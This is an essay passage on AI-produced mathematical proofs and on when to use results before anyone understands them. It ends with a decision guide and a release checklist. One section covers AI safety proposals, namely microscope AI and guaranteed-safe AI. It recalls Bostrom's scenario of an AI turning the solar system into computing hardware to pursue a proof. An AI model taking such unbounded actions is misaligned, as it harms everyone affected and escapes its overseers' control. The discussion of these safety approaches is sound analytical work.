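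De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine could check, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can pass on and use. Until recently, nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. They call OpenAI's theorem an answer and say that a solution needs both kinds of proof. They also recall the opposite failure, when Thurston announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces with incomplete proofs. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in 1993 that work of this sort could become a roadblock.

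Nguyen regards understanding as something of a luxury and thinks truths are worth having even when nobody can explain them. Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem suggests that understanding is more useful than that. Mathematicians used the chains he introduced for a century. Heawood used them to prove that five colours are enough, and they became a basic tool in Appel and Haken's correct proof of the theorem. That later proof has given readers the theorem and some skill in organizing large searches.

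The wait has done little harm, however. Mathematicians have used the theorem freely, and anyone who wants a better proof can look for one knowing that it isn't a waste of time. The case shows that nobody should promise that understanding will follow, but it doesn't show that checking first was a mistake.

### What later study costs

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said in an interview that people might fail to understand a machine proof because it is badly explained or because it is so complex that nobody could read it in a lifetime. He expects many mathematicians to work on a badly explained proof, with help from AI. A proof too complex to read would increase his confidence in a conjecture he already believed, but it wouldn't change his life as a mathematician much.

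Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that he personally would not consider a 20-billion-token Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a proof if nobody could read it. Reading that many tokens at five per second, without sleep, would take about 127 years.

Litt's distinction is useful, but people can't apply it when a proof first appears, because the length of the first version is a poor guide to how hard the proof will be to understand. Alpöge's archive looked like the second sort until Sernau's group published the compact edition five days later. That edition may still be hard to understand, but it is short enough to read. EQP's proof is only one page long, yet some of its equations are still unexplained after decades of work.

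Adam Brown of Google DeepMind expects AI to overtake people at explaining proofs as well as finding them, and says language models already explain unfamiliar subjects to him patiently. Tao also expects AI writing about mathematics to improve considerably, but he worries about proofs so polished that routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show the reader where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He learned how Bourgain thought by fighting through such papers, and later went looking for more.

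Cohn would probably agree, since he thinks nobody can learn anything deeply by absorbing it passively. If he is right, better explanations will make understanding easier, but each reader will still have to do some of the work.

The work of understanding also grows with the number of results. In October, Bumiller reported in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that OpenAI had released more than 350 findings in many fields. If a person needs two weeks to digest each one, 350 would take 700 weeks, or about 14 years. Fifty people could finish in 14 weeks, but only if each finding had an expert available. Mathematicians also get less credit for polishing somebody else's discovery than for making one, as Cohn notes, and few people will spend two weeks on unpleasant work that does nothing for their careers. Tao wants to change this by giving more prestige to exposition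 and refereeing and less to being first.

### What happens in the meantime

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration signed by Tao, Maynard, Peter Scholze and 22 other Fields medallists. They describe famous problems as landmarks. Solving one used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which people would then discuss and simplify for years until a student could learn them from a textbook. Advisers also choose problems that will develop their students' skills. The signatories fear that companies which use such problems as benchmarks will mass-produce true-or-false answers and ruin the conditions that produce new ideas. They also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to cite the earlier work an AI model has drawn on.

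Thurston had seen something like this happen without any machines. In the 1970s he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and advisers were telling students to stay out of it because Thurston was cleaning it out. He thought good questions remained. He blamed the departures partly on his own papers, which were correct but hard to read without background that few people shared, and partly on having given people answers when they wanted understanding. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people the background, and the field grew.

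This is the best evidence that a run of correct but poorly understood results can do harm. Thurston was one person, and others could ask him for help, but he still drove mathematicians out of a field. AI companies are now producing such results in many fields at once. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's internal model had solved entire research programmes, leaving young researchers little time to adapt. Tao told Bumiller that some of them may lose years of work. In an October lecture at Caltech, he said that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone is now actively harmful to mathematics in the long term.

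Maynard's complaint is mostly about how people behaved. He told NPR that the Navier–Stokes problem had been a chance to show what humans and AI can do together, but that the decisions of the people involved turned it into a "scrappy, messy battle". OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and explain its results. The group has no say in how fast the company works on new results.

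The declaration has critics too. In his reply, Nguyen compares mathematics to navigation. Finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody now mourns the skill that satellites replaced. The comparison is fair as a point about prestige but weaker when applied to studying proofs after they have been checked, because that requires people who still have the skill. If students stop entering a field, nobody will be left to understand its machine proofs.

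M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but thinks the signatories should have looked at their own institutions. Departments count papers and citations, and "publish or perish" is much older than language models. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He is right, and this means mathematicians can prevent some of the harm, for example by giving a doctoral student credit for explaining a machine proof of the theorem she had been trying to prove.

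A correct result can also cause harm. The results OpenAI announced in October included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. According to Live Science, a solution to P versus NP, the question of whether problems with easily checked answers are also easy to solve, might compromise most current encryption. If such a solution came with a fast method, attackers could use it long before anyone understood why it worked.

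### Studying a network instead of deploying it

Some writers on AI safety have proposed a way to check first and understand later that avoids harm in the meantime by never putting the system to work. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, suggested treating a trained network as a microscope. A network that predicts something well must have learned facts about it, and people could look inside the network to learn those facts too.

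Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) and made it a concrete proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). In this approach, which he calls microscope AI, developers would train a network only to make predictions. They would use interpretability tools, which analyse a network's internal activations, first to confirm that it is not pursuing goals of its own and then to extract what it has learned. People would make all the decisions.

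The search for concepts in AlphaZero tests the second half of this proposal on a small scale. Chess is a very favourable subject because its rules are exact and weaker copies of the network can stand in for students. Still, Schut and colleagues could only roughly describe the concepts they found, and the grandmasters improved modestly. By contrast, Go professionals, who mostly asked engines for moves and winning chances, made gains that researchers could measure across thousands of games.

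The two experiences suggest that people currently learn more from a network's outputs than from its insides, though they aren't directly comparable, because the Go players had years to study and the four grandmasters had a few dozen puzzles. A company that used its network only as a microscope would probably fall behind one that let it act, and Hubinger recognized that this approach would struggle wherever people want systems that do things for them.

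Microscope AI also depends entirely on later study succeeding, and that study would recover a network's mistakes along with whatever it got right. In 2022, someone who extracted what KataGo had learned about large rings of stones would have wrongly concluded that such rings were safe.

### Guarantees for AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, would let people use a system that nobody understands, as long as it comes with a guarantee that a machine can check. The guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that people can audit.

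Suppose an AI system runs a pump for a tank that holds 1,000 litres. The specification is that the tank never overflows. According to the world model, water flows in at no more than 50 litres a minute, and the pump removes 60 litres a minute and starts within three minutes of a signal. If the system always sends the signal when the tank reaches 800 litres, at most 3 × 50 = 150 more litres arrive before the pump starts, so the level never goes above 950. The proof holds whether a person wrote the controller or it is a neural network that nobody can read, provided someone can prove that it always sends the signal.

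Now a storm raises the inflow to 70 litres a minute. By the time the pump starts, the tank would need to hold 800 + 210 = 1,010 litres, so it overflows. The proof is still valid, because it covers only inflows of at most 50 litres a minute.

Pure mathematics has no close counterpart to the world model, because physical events can't change the whole numbers. The guarantee for an AI system therefore needs measurements as evidence, which the Riemann proof did not. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include uncertainty, so a designer could allow for inflows of up to 100 litres a minute. The pump would then have to remove at least 100 litres a minute, and the signal would have to come by the time the tank reaches 700 litres, because another 300 litres could arrive in the three minutes before the pump starts. The designer would still have to know that the inflow won't exceed 100 litres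 a minute.

The old objection by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis is also stronger here. "The tank never overflows" is a short specification, while "the system never harms anyone" has no agreed mathematical form, and an attempt to write one might be too long for any group of people to check. Meta's formal textbooks showed what can happen when AI models do most of this checking. The approach looks most promising for systems with a narrow job and a physical setting that engineers already model well.

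Checking an output also guarantees nothing about how the system produced it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI system asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on it. Lean would accept the resulting proof, and a specification that covers only the output would not rule out this harm. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore need a specification that covers everything the system does.

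### A decision guide

Waiting for full understanding is often unnecessary and sometimes a mistake. The table gives a starting point for common situations.

| Situation | Use the result now? | What would end the wait |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof of a short, vetted statement, and you need only the theorem | Yes | |
| The same proof, but you need a lemma or a method from the paper beside it | No | You or another expert has checked that passage |
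| A counterexample that anyone can verify with a short calculation | Yes, to stop trying to prove the conjecture | |
| A long machine proof with no certificate | Only as an assumption that you state openly | A formal proof, or experts who have read it all |
| An engine's move in a game | Yes, if you can afford to lose and know the follow-up | |
| An engine-like estimate where a mistake is expensive | No | Tests against opponents or conditions that it did not train on |
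| An AI system with a formal guarantee about the physical world | Only in trials where failures are small and reversible | Measurements that support the world model |
| A correct result that could do damage, such as a way to break encryption | Not in public | The people at risk have protected themselves |

The two rows about a formal proof can apply to the same person. A number theorist may cite the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions without studying its proof, but she has to study the chain of theta lifts if she wants to adapt it.

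Tao's rule is that authors who can't give a clear expert talk on their result shouldn't publish it. Taken literally, this would have kept Alpöge's code from the people who later shrank it. A sensible compromise is to release the object and its certificate immediately, label it as unexplained, and reserve publication credit for whoever explains it.

Whoever releases a result early should record enough for somebody else to study it:

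- **The exact claim.** Give the formal statement, the list of axioms, and the versions of Lean and Mathlib. A reader in ten years has to be able to run the same check on the same files.
- **The route.** Keep the prompts, the toy problems and the failed attempts. Alpöge led Claude to theta lifts from a toy problem, and that problem could help a reader more than thousands of files of code. A log of millions of messages is too long to read, but people can search it.
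- **The departures.** Note every place where the formal proof and the prose use different arguments. The person or program that writes the formal proof can do this cheaply at the time, and it is slow work for anyone else.
- **The network.** For an engine, save the weights, the search settings and copies from earlier in training. McGrath and colleagues could tell when AlphaZero acquired a concept only because such copies existed, and Schut and colleagues used them as students.
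- **The sources.** The Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, from June 2026, asks authors to disclose the tools and computing resources they used. It also asks them to search actively for the earlier work behind a result, and to admit it openly when they can't trace the source of an idea.
- **Permission.** Add a licence that lets people copy, cut and rewrite the material.
- **The readers.** List who has run a checker, who has read which part, and who is willing to answer questions about it. News reports use "checked" for all three.
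- **The person responsible.** Name somebody who has agreed to explain the result, and set a date for reporting progress. If nobody has agreed, write that down too, because a later reader may otherwise assume that somebody once understood it.
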